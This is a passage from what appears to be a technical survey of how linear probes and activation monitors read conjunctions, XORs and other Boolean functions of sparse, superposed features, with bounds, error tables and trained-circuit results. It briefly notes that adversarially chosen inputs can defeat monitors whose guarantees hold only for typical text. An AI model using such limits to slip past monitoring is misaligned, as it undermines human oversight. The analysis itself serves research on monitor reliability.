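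Evaluators of a two-feature detector should therefore report results separately for inputs with neither feature on, exactly one on, and both on. They should also state whether they balanced the test set and, if so, whether by label or by setting. Random sampling rarely supplies enough inputs with both features on. At p = 0.01, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none, and collecting 100 takes about a million inputs. Evaluators will usually have to search for such inputs or write them.

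### Writing functions as sums of ANDs

The formula XOR = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ is an example of another expansion, in which every term is an AND of some of the features. Each Boolean function has exactly one. For instance:

- OR = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂
- majority of 3 = b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃ − 2b₁b₂b₃
- parity of 3 = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃

Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, consider this expansion into ANDs better suited to small p than the Fourier expansion, whose coefficients change with p. The AND expansion is also easier to evaluate on sparse inputs. An AND is zero unless all its features are on, so when n features are on, at most 2ⁿ terms are nonzero, including the constant. In the Fourier expansion, every parity is +1 or −1 on every input, so all the terms have to be added up even when every feature is off.

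If at most s features are ever on together, any product of more than s features is always zero. Every Boolean function of the features is then exactly a polynomial of degree at most s, however many features there are. For example, every function is linear if at most one feature is on at a time, and needs only terms for single features and pairs if at most two are.

The coefficient of b₁b₂ has a simple meaning. With all other features off, it is

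f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The coefficient of b₁b₂ is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. It is zero for any linear score, which is why no linear score can equal XOR exactly. The coefficient measures how far a function departs from adding the two features' separate effects, and it does not depend on how often the features occur together. But the terms are correlated, since b₁b₂ can be on only when b₁ is. Their squared coefficients therefore do not add up to the variance, so finding the linear share of the variance still requires the z's.

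ORs of small ANDs can also approximate many larger rules on rare features. Friedgut showed that when each feature is on half the time, a function with small total influence depends almost entirely on a few features. Total influence is, up to a constant, p(1 − p) times the average number of features whose switching would change the output, where p is the probability that a feature is on. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) gives a counterexample for rare features. The OR of 1/p features has small total influence, but no function of a few features approximates it well. Friedgut conjectured that an OR of small ANDs would always closely approximate a function with small total influence, provided that turning a feature on never switches the function off. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) proves this, with a limit on the size of the ANDs that does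 not depend on the total number of features. The two-pair monitor, "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", is already an OR of small ANDs.

### Features that occur together

Features of real text are not independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.8 million chunks of Wikipedia text. "December" tended to appear with "Christmas", and months with neighbouring months.

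Suppose two features are each on with the same small probability p, and let c be the probability that one is on given that the other is. By symmetry, the best linear fit depends only on the count n, so the linear share is the squared correlation between the function and n. Ignoring terms of order p², the variance of n is 2p(1 + c). The AND has variance pc and covariance 2pc with n, while for XOR both quantities are 2p(1 − c). The linear shares are therefore approximately

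AND: 2c/(1 + c)

XOR: (1 − c)/(1 + c)

Independent features have c = p, which gives the earlier shares of 2% for AND and 98% for XOR at p = 0.01. If each feature is present half the time when the other is (c = 1/2), the shares are about 67% for AND and 33% for XOR, even though both features are still rare. The two shares are equal at c = 1/3. The order of AND and XOR therefore reverses because the features seldom occur together, not just because each is rare.

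The expansion into ANDs holds for any distribution because it matches the function on every input. High accuracy still doesn't show that a rule computes the right function. With p = 0.01 and c = 1/2, using OR to predict XOR is 99.5% accurate but wrong whenever both features are on.

XOR also remains unreadable to a linear probe as long as all four combinations of the two features' values occur. If one combination never occurs, a linear probe can read XOR. For example, if every text that mentions Paris also mentions France, then XOR equals b₁ − b₂, where b₁ is 1 when the text mentions France and b₂ is 1 when it mentions Paris. Perfect probe accuracy on such a pair is therefore not evidence that the model has computed an XOR.

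## What does superposition take away?

So far we have assumed that the feature directions are perpendicular. In superposition they overlap, which makes some threshold functions unreadable and reduces the margin of most of the others.

### Weights that a probe cannot have

As noted earlier, a probe's d activation weights determine its weights on all m features. Written as a list v, those feature weights are

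v = Φᵀw

The possible lists of feature weights therefore fill a subspace of at most d dimensions inside an m-dimensional space. Every linear relation among the feature directions also constrains the weights, and there are at least m − d independent relations. For example, if φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, then v₃ = v₁ + v₂ for every probe, no matter how much data it was trained on.

The constraints do little to restrict a probe's weights on any small group of features. If the directions of d features are linearly independent, a probe can have any weights on those d features, and these then fix the other m − d weights. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe for a conjunction of five features can therefore have exactly the weights it needs on those five. But its weights on all the other features should be zero, and there are usually too many of them for that to be possible.

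*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a geometric test for whether a linear probe can still detect a function of the features under superposition. The activation vectors of all inputs on which the function is on, together with all their weighted averages, form one convex hull, and those of the inputs on which it is off form another. A linear probe can separate the two groups exactly when the hulls do not meet, and its best margin is half the distance between them. If the hulls do meet, some weighted average of the "on" vectors equals some weighted average of the "off" vectors. Because a linear probe's score for an average is the average of its scores, no linear probe can then classify every input correctly.

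### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example is the opening one, which has three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and at most two features on. The three vectors sum to zero, so every probe's weights satisfy v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. The all-off input maps to the origin. The other six inputs form a regular hexagon around it, because φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₃ and likewise for the other pairs.

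A linear probe can still detect the AND of features 1 and 2. Its only positive case is the corner −φ₃, whose direction lies between those of φ₁ and φ₂. The line through φ₁ and φ₂ is at a distance of 1/2 from the origin, and −φ₃ is at a distance of 1, so the gap is 1/2. The best margin is half the gap, or 0.25, compared with 0.354 when the feature directions are perpendicular.

A linear probe can no longer detect the OR of features 1 and 2. The OR is true when only feature 2 is on, which gives the activation φ₂, and when only features 1 and 3 are on, which gives φ₁ + φ₃ = −φ₂. The activation with all features off is midway between these two points. If both points score above the probe's threshold, so does the all-off activation, even though the OR is false there.

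| Function (at most two of three features on) | Best margin, perpendicular | Best margin, 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| 1 but not 2 | 0.354 | 0.433 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.354 | unreadable |
| At least two of the three | 0.289 | unreadable |
| Any of the three | 0.289 | unreadable |

Overlap between two feature directions can make "1 but not 2" easier to detect. If ρ is their inner product and no other feature interferes, the best margin is ½√((1 + ρ)/2) for AND and ½√((1 − ρ)/2) for "1 but not 2". A negative ρ therefore widens the margin for "1 but not 2", where a probe has to tell the features apart, and narrows it for AND, where the probe has to add them up. A positive ρ does the reverse.

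Of the 128 Boolean functions on these seven inputs, a linear probe can read 72 when the feature directions are perpendicular and 38 when they are superposed in the plane, a loss of almost half. The 72 are what remains of the 104 threshold functions of three features after merging those that differ only on the excluded all-on input. In the plane, a line can cut off any run of neighbouring corners of the hexagon. The origin must fall on the side with more corners, or on either side if the corners split three and three, which gives 38 functions.

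A nonlinear reader could still compute all the lost functions, since the seven activation vectors are all different. For example, it could compute "1 or 2" by checking that the vector is neither zero nor φ₃. This no longer holds if all three features can be on together, because the all-on and all-off inputs then have the same activation vector. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this collision to show that there are ambiguities no decoder can resolve.

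Shi and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which two features point in opposite directions along a line, so that a = b₁ − b₂. Replacing negative values of a with zero recovers feature 1 exactly unless both features are on, but the best linear estimate of feature 1 explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. They conclude that a poor linear fit does not show that a feature is absent. An alarm that applies a threshold of 1/2 to the same linear score does as well as the nonlinear method, since it is also wrong only when both features are on.

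### Guarantees for every input

A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to keep directions apart. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions linear probes need to read every one of m features when any s of them or fewer can be on at once. They prove that the number is at least on the order of (s²/log s)·log(m/s) and at most on the order of s² log m. If the reader can be nonlinear, an older result from compressed sensing shows that on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions is enough. All these bounds grow only logarithmically with m, so for a fixed s, the number of features a layer can hold is exponential in its dimension for both linear and nonlinear readers. But as s increases, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as s² for linear probes, compared with roughly s for nonlinear readers.

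The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. If each entry of each direction is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, and d is about 4(s/ε)² ln m, then with positive probability no two directions overlap by more than ε/s. The s active features then disturb any read-out by at most ε in total.

The lower bound comes from the m × m table RΦ, which lists each probe's weight on each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a square table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any group of m/(4s + 1) features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/s. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then gives a minimum number of such pairs, which is large enough that some probe must receive interference of more than ε/s from each of at least 2s features. At least s of these features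 push the probe's score in the same direction. Turning on only s of those shifts the score by more than ε, and the probe fails.

The s² lower bound still holds when scores only need to fall on the right side of a threshold, rather than be accurate. Garg and colleagues prove this for on/off features, each with its own threshold. They use a similar argument, in which s features that each contribute more than 1/s of what feature i contributes are together enough to push feature i's score over its threshold. The bound therefore also covers SAE latents with fixed thresholds.

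For a million features with 100 on at a time, the lower-bound formula for linear readers gives about 20,000 dimensions and the nonlinear formula about 920. Both formulas omit constants, so these figures compare rates of growth and do not estimate real widths. Garg and colleagues state the threshold version for s < √m, which holds here, but Alon's theorem as they apply it requires s²(4s + 1) < m, which does not hold. With 50 features on, that condition holds, and the formulas give about 6,300 and 500. The omitted constants can be large. For an error of at most 1/2 with 100 features on, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

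The nonlinear reader has its own drawbacks. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. This requires every feature direction as an input and solving an optimisation problem for each activation vector. As Shi and colleagues point out, the directions must also have suitable properties. Random directions usually have them, but the three in the plane do not.

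Linear rules cannot read every feature of real dictionaries on every input. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released decoder matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a hybrid language model. For each matrix, they calculated a number of active features at which there must be at least one feature that no linear rule can read correctly on every input. These numbers ranged from 13 to 45, whereas the SAEs described earlier have 64 to 160 latents active at a time.

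### Typical inputs

The inputs behind these failures are very unusual, because all the interfering features have to shift the probe's score in the same direction. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the eight that overlap most with φ₁ would together give a probe for feature 1 a score of about 0.56, enough to cross a threshold of 1/2 although feature 1 is off. Eight features picked at random would typically move the score by only 0.04.

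Vompa proves a guarantee for the typical case. Fix the set of active features first, then draw all the feature directions at random. The overlap between two random unit vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Overlaps with s active features partly cancel, so their sum has a variance of about s/d, and its typical size grows with √s instead of s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every read-out is within ε of the truth if

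d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

If 100 of a million features are on, and we allow an error of at most 1/2 and a 1% probability of failure, this comes to about 15,000 dimensions. The random construction that works for every input needs 2.2 million dimensions for the same error.

The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for all possible inputs, while Vompa requires the directions to work only for an input chosen without regard to them. Ordinary text may be close to the second case, but a person trying to get past a monitor has no reason to limit themselves to ordinary text.

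Vompa's formula also covers all m read-outs at once, whereas a monitor for a single property can work with fewer dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.156. A threshold of 1/2 is 3.2 standard deviations above the score of an inactive feature. If interference follows a normal distribution, one probe gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs. A million probes would give nearly 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 true detections.

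### Interference in a conjunction

The same reasoning extends to an AND of k features. The simplest probe sums the k read-outs, so w = φ₁ + … + φₖ, and keeps the threshold of k − 1/2. Without interference, a near miss scores k − 1, which is 1/2 below the threshold.

Now suppose s other features are also on. Each of them overlaps with all k of the directions in the sum. It adds k random terms of variance 1/d to the score, so the variance of the total interference is about

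ks/d

(The k directions also overlap slightly with one another, but this matters little when s is much larger than k.) A near miss causes a false alarm when the interference exceeds 1/2, which happens with the probability that a normal variable lies more than ½√(d/(ks)) standard deviations above its mean. For d = 4,096 and s = 100:

| Features in the AND (k) | Standard deviation of interference | False alarms on near misses | Dimensions needed for 1% |
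|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 2,200 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 4,300 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3.2% | 6,500 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 7.6% | 10,800 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 16% | 21,600 |

For k = 1, a near miss is an input without the feature. The probe misses true conjunctions at the same rates as it accepts near misses, because the threshold is halfway between the two. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. For small k, inputs that lack two or more of the features rarely cause false positives. In a two-way AND, an input with neither feature on would need interference of 1.5, almost seven standard deviations, to cross the threshold.

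These error rates follow from the margins found earlier. Rescaling w to length 1 turns the distance of 1/2 into the margin 1/(2√k) and the interference into noise with standard deviation √(s/d). So for any threshold function of a few features, the error rate on the inputs nearest the threshold depends on the margin times √(d/s), where √(d/s) is 6.4 in this example. A twenty-way AND has a margin of 0.11 and would get about 24% of its near misses wrong. The rule with twenty alternating exceptions is also a threshold function, but its margin is below 0.00006, so a probe for it would do no better than chance on its hardest inputs. With random directions, superposition mostly takes away functions whose margins were already small.

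### How realistic is the noise estimate?

The estimate assumes squared overlaps of about 1/d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured overlaps in the output layers of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the models became wider. This supports the scaling, but the directions a model uses to predict tokens may not resemble those it uses for concepts in its middle layers.

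Choosing better probe directions cannot reduce average interference much. If each probe gives its own feature a weight of 1, the mean squared weight on the other features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), whatever the directions. Borobia and colleagues derive this known bound from the limit on the rank of RΦ. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is only 0.4% below 1/d. They found that random directions almost reach the bound. All 40 released matrices do worse than random ones, with a mean squared interference 0.6% to 20% above the bound even under the best linear read-out. A 20% increase would raise the false-alarm rate for a two-way AND from 1.2% to 1.9%. SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models were within 0.7% of the bound, so the excess seems to come from what the model had learned.

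A single probe can do better than averages over all features suggest, because it can be perpendicular to any few hundred chosen directions with little loss of margin. Making w perpendicular to 400 random directions in 4,096 dimensions reduces both its length and the margin by about 5%. This is useless against a million equally rare features. But if 400 common features account for half of the 100 that are on in a typical text, removing their interference would cut the false-alarm rate of a five-way AND on near misses from 7.6% to about 2.7%. Training on labelled text can find such weights, so the table probably overstates error rates where a few features account for much of the activity.

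The estimate is also too optimistic because the number of active features varies. If half of all inputs have 50 other features on and half have 150, the average is still 100, but the two-way AND's false-alarm rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.6%. Almost all of those false alarms occur on the inputs with 150 other features on.

### When features are correlated

Borobia and colleagues show that the average squared error of a linear read-out depends only on how often each feature is on and how often each pair is on together. But which inputs can occur at all determines whether a threshold can separate two groups of them without error. Correlations therefore change the amount of interference, but they make a lost function readable again only if they rule out some inputs. In the plane, for example, the OR of features 1 and 2 becomes readable again, with a margin of 0.25, if feature 3 never occurs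 with either of them.

Networks may arrange their directions to take advantage of this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is on and could make another look on when it is off. In simultaneous interference, both are on and could look like one feature at double strength. Toy models seem to tolerate the first kind but avoid the second, by giving overlapping directions only to features that seldom occur together.

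Prieto and colleagues found that co-occurring features can instead get similar directions. They trained small networks to compress twelve features with circular correlations, like those among the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged all the features in a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten, they formed pairs of opposite directions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favoured the correlated arrangement in networks trained on words from Wikipedia. In such an arrangement, "December" adds to the score for "Christmas", which usually helps. If correlations confine the feature values to a space of at most d dimensions, a linear reader can recover all of them exactly, even though m is larger than d.

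This kind of help can also cause false alarms when a probe detects a conjunction. Suppose a probe adds the directions for "Christmas" and "December", and that "snow", "winter" and "January" each overlap with the sum by 0.1. A text that mentions Christmas and all three of these related features, but not December, scores 1.3 on average instead of 1. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, its chance of a false alarm rises from 1.2% to 18%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 would bring that chance back to 1.2%, but the probe would then miss about 18% of the texts that mention both Christmas and December without any of the related features. Unlike random interference, this error has a consistent direction, and it affects unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

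## When does a layer of neurons make conjunctions and parities readable?

A linear probe cannot multiply two features, but an earlier layer of the network can. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The AND neuron described earlier computes ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), which equals b₁b₂, the term that no linear score contains. A probe that receives this neuron's output along with the two features can match all sixteen Boolean functions of those features exactly. For example, XOR is b₁ + b₂ − 2ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1).

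In general, a probe on a layer's outputs can equal any function in their span, meaning any weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant. Functions of the count n of k features need at most k − 1 neurons. The neurons ReLU(n − 1), ReLU(n − 2) and so on up to ReLU(n − k + 1) each bend at a different whole number, so a weighted sum of them, n and a constant can take any k + 1 values. The parity of three features is

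n − 2ReLU(n − 1) + 2ReLU(n − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as n goes from 0 to 3. An AND of any number of features needs only one neuron, ReLU(n − k + 1). The monitor for "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", which no single probe on the features can compute, needs two neurons, one for each pair. A probe that adds their outputs and applies a threshold of 1/2 is then always right.

A neuron can help make the AND of two features readable without computing AND itself, as long as its output is not just the sum of the features' separate effects. This means f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) must not be zero. ReLU(b₁ + b₂) fails this test because its input is never negative, so it only adds the features. ReLU(b₁ − b₂) passes, and b₁ − ReLU(b₁ − b₂) is again the AND. Almost any nonlinearity within the range of the neuron's input is enough, which is why neurons with random weights are useful.

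### Every pair at once

With a million features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 500 billion neurons. Hänni and colleagues call the task of making the ANDs of all pairs readable together "universal AND", and they solve it by sharing neurons between pairs.

Suppose first that each feature has its own separate input to the layer. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has bias −1, so a neuron outputs something only when at least two of its features are on. To read "1 and 2", average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. What each of these neurons outputs depends on r, the number of other active features connected to it:

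- both 1 and 2 on: 1 + r
- only one of them on: r
- neither on: r − 1, or 0 if r is 0

If no other features are active, the average is exactly right. Each additional active feature raises it by at most the fraction of the pair's neurons that also connect to that feature, which is about p. The error is therefore small when few features are active and p is small. But p cannot be too small, because only about dp² of the d neurons connect to any given pair. Hänni and colleagues set p at about log² m/√d, which leaves about log⁴ m neurons for each pair. Their guarantee covers every input with at most s active features, because once the random subsets all have small overlaps, no choice of s features can produce a large error.

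For a fixed s, the number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε², where ε is the permitted error. Shi and colleagues give the power as log⁸ m and warn that this is about 25 billion for a million features. If the permitted error is 1/4, dividing by ε² raises the number to 400 billion neurons, not much fewer than the 500 billion needed to give each pair of features its own neuron.

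That figure comes from a general proof, and classification with a threshold needs far fewer neurons. Suppose at most three features are on. A true conjunction always scores at least 1. A near miss, with one of the pair's features and two others on, scores 1 or more only if at least as many of the pair's neurons connect to both other features as to neither. With p = 1/4, on average one sixteenth of the pair's neurons connect to both and nine sixteenths to neither. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far random sums stray from their averages, the chance of such a failure is at most e^(−d/64). Inputs with neither of the pair's features on are much less likely to cause a failure. A million features offer about 2.5 × 10²³ choices of a pair and two others, so about 3,750 neurons reduce the chance of any failure to 1%. If there are no failures, a threshold just below 1 classifies all 500 billion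 ANDs correctly, although the margin for the worst pairs may be very thin.

### Superposed inputs and random weights

The layer's inputs may themselves be in superposition, in which case a neuron has to read its features through directions that overlap with those of other features. If the neuron connects to pm features and each read-out has an error of about 1/√d from each unrelated active feature, the errors from s active features add up to about √(spm/d). This total must be well below 1, and p must be at least about 1/√d for any neurons to connect to both features in a given pair. Together these conditions require d to exceed about (sm)^(2/3).

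Hänni and colleagues give a width of about m^(2/3) in their abstract, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their theorem for the same task lowers this to about √m/ε² by using a specially constructed encoding of the features, and Shi and colleagues also list the smaller figure. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, before including logarithmic factors and dividing by ε².

Hänni and colleagues also prove that the weights don't have to be designed. They draw every weight from a normal distribution, use no biases, and assume that all activation vectors have about the same length. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, the probe gives a weight of +1 to neurons whose responses to the two features have the same sign and −1 to the rest. If either feature is off, the sign of a neuron's response to it doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the positive and negative terms cancel on average.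 When both are on, the features reinforce each other in neurons with matching signs and partly cancel in the others. The inputs to the matching neurons are therefore spread more widely, and because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, a wider spread means a larger average output. The difference between the two groups' outputs indicates the AND, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

A conjunction can therefore be readable in an untrained layer. As Shi and colleagues point out, a successful probe for an AND does not show that later layers use that AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why researchers can find XORs in language models with linear probes.

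### Passing the result to another layer

As shown earlier, a neuron that computes an AND can double the error in its inputs. Over five layers, an error of 1% could therefore become 32%. The remedy is to round the values between steps. For a single feature with score x, two neurons are enough:

2ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2ReLU(x − 3/4)

This equals 0 for every x up to 1/4 and 1 for every x from 3/4 upwards. A network in superposition does not have two neurons for every feature, so Hänni and colleagues construct a shared correction layer that reduces the interference in all the features at once. They alternate this layer with layers of ANDs to build a network that imitates a Boolean circuit of width m, though it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The network has width about m^(2/3)s² and twice the circuit's depth. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is only a sketch with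 draft supporting material.

Features that are merely separable are harder to compute with. Hänni and colleagues give the example of a square of inputs (x₁, x₂), with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature i is on when xᵢ is positive, so a threshold at zero separates each feature perfectly. But some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the AND of the two features can differ between two nearly identical inputs. A layer with finite weights cannot turn an arbitrarily small difference into a fixed gap, so no such layer can make the AND readable to within any ε below 1/2.

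Hänni and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that no layer can even make the AND separable, but their example does not support this. The score x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so it is positive exactly when both features are on, and three neurons can compute it. What may fail to carry over is a usable margin. If every input were at least γ from each boundary, two neurons per feature could first convert the scores to exact zeros and ones:

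(ReLU(x + γ) − ReLU(x − γ))/(2γ)

The smaller the margin γ, the larger the weights, and the more they amplify noise near the boundary.

### A circuit found by training

These constructions show what a layer can compute with suitable weights, but training might produce different weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on the universal-AND task with 100 separate inputs, exactly three of them on at a time. A second, linear layer read out the AND of every pair. Because most pairs have neither feature on, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with neither, one or both features on contributed equally.

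The trained neurons connected to every input, with weights that took roughly two values. Typical values were 0.1, for about three quarters of the inputs, and −0.25 for the rest. Relative to any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 only on input 1, B2 only on input 2, and C on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

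| Neurons | Both inputs off | Only input 1 on | Only input 2 on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Since the four classes respond in linearly independent ways, other weights produce any other function of the two inputs. XOR is

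(20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C)

This gives (20/3)(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.10) = 0 when both inputs are off, (20/3)(0.15) = 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are on.

The XOR read-out amplifies noise more than the AND read-out because its weights are larger, up to 13.3 in size compared with 4. Suppose the other active inputs add independent noise of equal variance to every neuron. The four classes contain 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 of the neurons, and an average over fewer neurons is noisier. The XOR formula then has about 7.3 times the noise variance of the AND formula, mostly because it puts its largest weight on class C, which has the fewest neurons. If the probe can also add a constant, it can depend less on class C. The best XOR read-out then has about 3.9 times the variance of the best AND read-out, or about twice the typical error. The identity XOR = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ would suggest this doubling, since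 it contains twice the product. Newgas infers that a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to choose a single feature over an XOR when the training data fit both.

Newgas estimates that the noise variance of this dense circuit grows as s²/d, compared with s/(√d log² m) for the random-subset construction. The dense circuit uses far more neurons for each AND, which adds noise but also gives more outputs to average over. By this estimate it is less noisy when s is well below √d/log² m. However, the comparison is for large networks, and with m = 100 and d = 1,000 the limit is only about 1.5, which is less than the three inputs that were on. At this size, the "sparse" random-subset construction would also connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, making it more like the dense circuit than its name suggests.

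The dense circuit depends on the inputs being sparse. With about ten or more of the 100 inputs on, training began to produce simpler solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. In one of them the output was roughly 0.4(b₁ + b₂), a linear score. Least squares gives 0.4 if the three cases (neither, one or both inputs on) count equally and the score has no constant, because 0.4 minimises v² + (2v − 1)². A threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 still detects the AND, but a linear probe on the inputs could do the same without the neurons. In other runs the first layer barely changed from its random starting weights, so nearly all the learning was in the read-out. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and obtained similar read-outs. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

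The loss also affects which solution a network learns. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a layer of 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. When trained on squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed the ReLU for all 100, with each input coded by five to seven neurons that it shared with other inputs. To test whether the network relied on these codes, the experimenters moved one input's activity pattern onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the one for the second input.

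### Why larger combinations cost more

Combining more features leaves fewer neurons for each combination. Newgas's scheme needs four classes of neurons for two inputs, eight for three, and 2ᵏ for k. If 1,000 neurons divide evenly, each class has 250 neurons for two inputs, about 31 for five and about one for ten, so averaging removes less noise as inputs are added. Newgas therefore expects models to use several layers for complicated functions.

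The random-subset construction has the same difficulty, because only a fraction pᵏ of the neurons connect to all k features. Changing the bias to −(k − 1) makes it compute k-way ANDs. Take a million separate inputs again, with at most k + 1 of them on. The earlier calculation, with the best p for each k, shows that these numbers of neurons are enough for a threshold to read every k-way AND correctly with 99% probability:

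| Features in the AND | Best p | Neurons connected to all of them | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 in 16 | 3,750 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 in 37 | 16,500 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1 in 172 | 202,000 |

Probes also need more dimensions when they read combinations directly from superposed features, without a layer of neurons in between. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions they need when the feature directions are random and s of the m features, chosen at random, are on. The paper uses one threshold unit for each possible combination of k features and requires all the units to be right at once.

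For AND, the required dimension follows from the worst read-outs. Interference has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). Among the s active features, the most extreme read-outs are about λ₁ = √(2 ln s) standard deviations from their true values, and among the m − s inactive features, about λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)). The most dangerous near miss combines k − 1 active features that read too high with an inactive feature that also reads too high. The weakest true conjunction combines k active features that read too low. One threshold has to fit between the two, although their scores without interference differ by only 1, so

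d > s((2k − 1)λ₁ + λ₀)²

In an OR, the threshold has to separate inputs with none of the k features on from inputs with one on. Most of the errors then come from inactive features. There are far more of these, so their extremes are larger, and the requirement becomes s(λ₁ + (2k − 1)λ₀)². For a million features with 100 on, the formulas give:

| Function, for every choice of features | Dimensions needed |
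|---|---|
| A single feature | 6,900 |
| AND of 2 | 20,600 |
| OR of 2 | 35,400 |
| AND of 3 | 41,700 |
| Majority of 3 | 61,900 |
| OR of 3 | 86,000 |
| AND of 5 | 106,000 |

The formulas become exact only as s and m/s grow. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 1,024 of about a trillion features active, all units were right in at most 3.8% of trials at 0.9 times the predicted dimension, and in 83% to 98% at 1.2 times. These results are for random inputs. If someone can choose the active features based on the feature directions, even two-way ANDs need a dimension that grows as s² instead of s.

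A nonlinear layer can avoid much of this difficulty by applying a threshold to each feature before combining them. Each feature then has its own gap of 1 between on and off, instead of sharing one gap with the others. In the example with a million features, 6,900 dimensions are enough to recover every feature, and ANDs of any size can then be computed exactly. Recovering every feature would take one threshold unit per feature, but monitoring a single conjunction of k features takes only k units.

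In the earlier estimate for 4,096 dimensions with 100 other features on, a single probe for a five-way AND gives a false alarm on 7.6% of near misses. Applying a threshold of 1/2 to each feature first reduces this to about 0.07%, because a near miss then causes a false alarm only if the missing feature's read-out crosses its threshold. The chance of missing a true conjunction also falls, from 7.6% to about 0.35%. This is five times as high as the new false alarm rate because any of the five features can fail to cross.

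### How many conjunctions fit in a network?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how large a network must be to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They prove a lower bound by counting. The same m′ ANDs can appear in m′! different orders, so the network's parameters need log₂(m′!) bits, on the order of m′ log m′, to specify which order it computes. They assume nothing about the network's structure, and the bound grows at the same rate even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction (less than half) of a suitable set of test inputs.

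A million ANDs require about 18.5 million bits of parameters. A single square matrix with 8-bit entries would need at least 1,520 neurons on each side to hold that many bits. With a fixed number of square layers and fixed bits per parameter, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′).

Their own construction nearly reaches this limit, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. (The abstract gives a slightly smaller number of neurons, but the detailed results support this one.) When each feature appears in only a few of the ANDs, the construction assigns every AND its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Each of the two features adds 1 to the channel when it is on, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both are on. The network then averages over the channel, compresses the results back into superposition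 and rounds them so that errors do not build up from layer to layer. Output channels would interfere too much for features that appear in many ANDs, so each of those features has its own code that all its pairs reuse, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Later experiments found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent.

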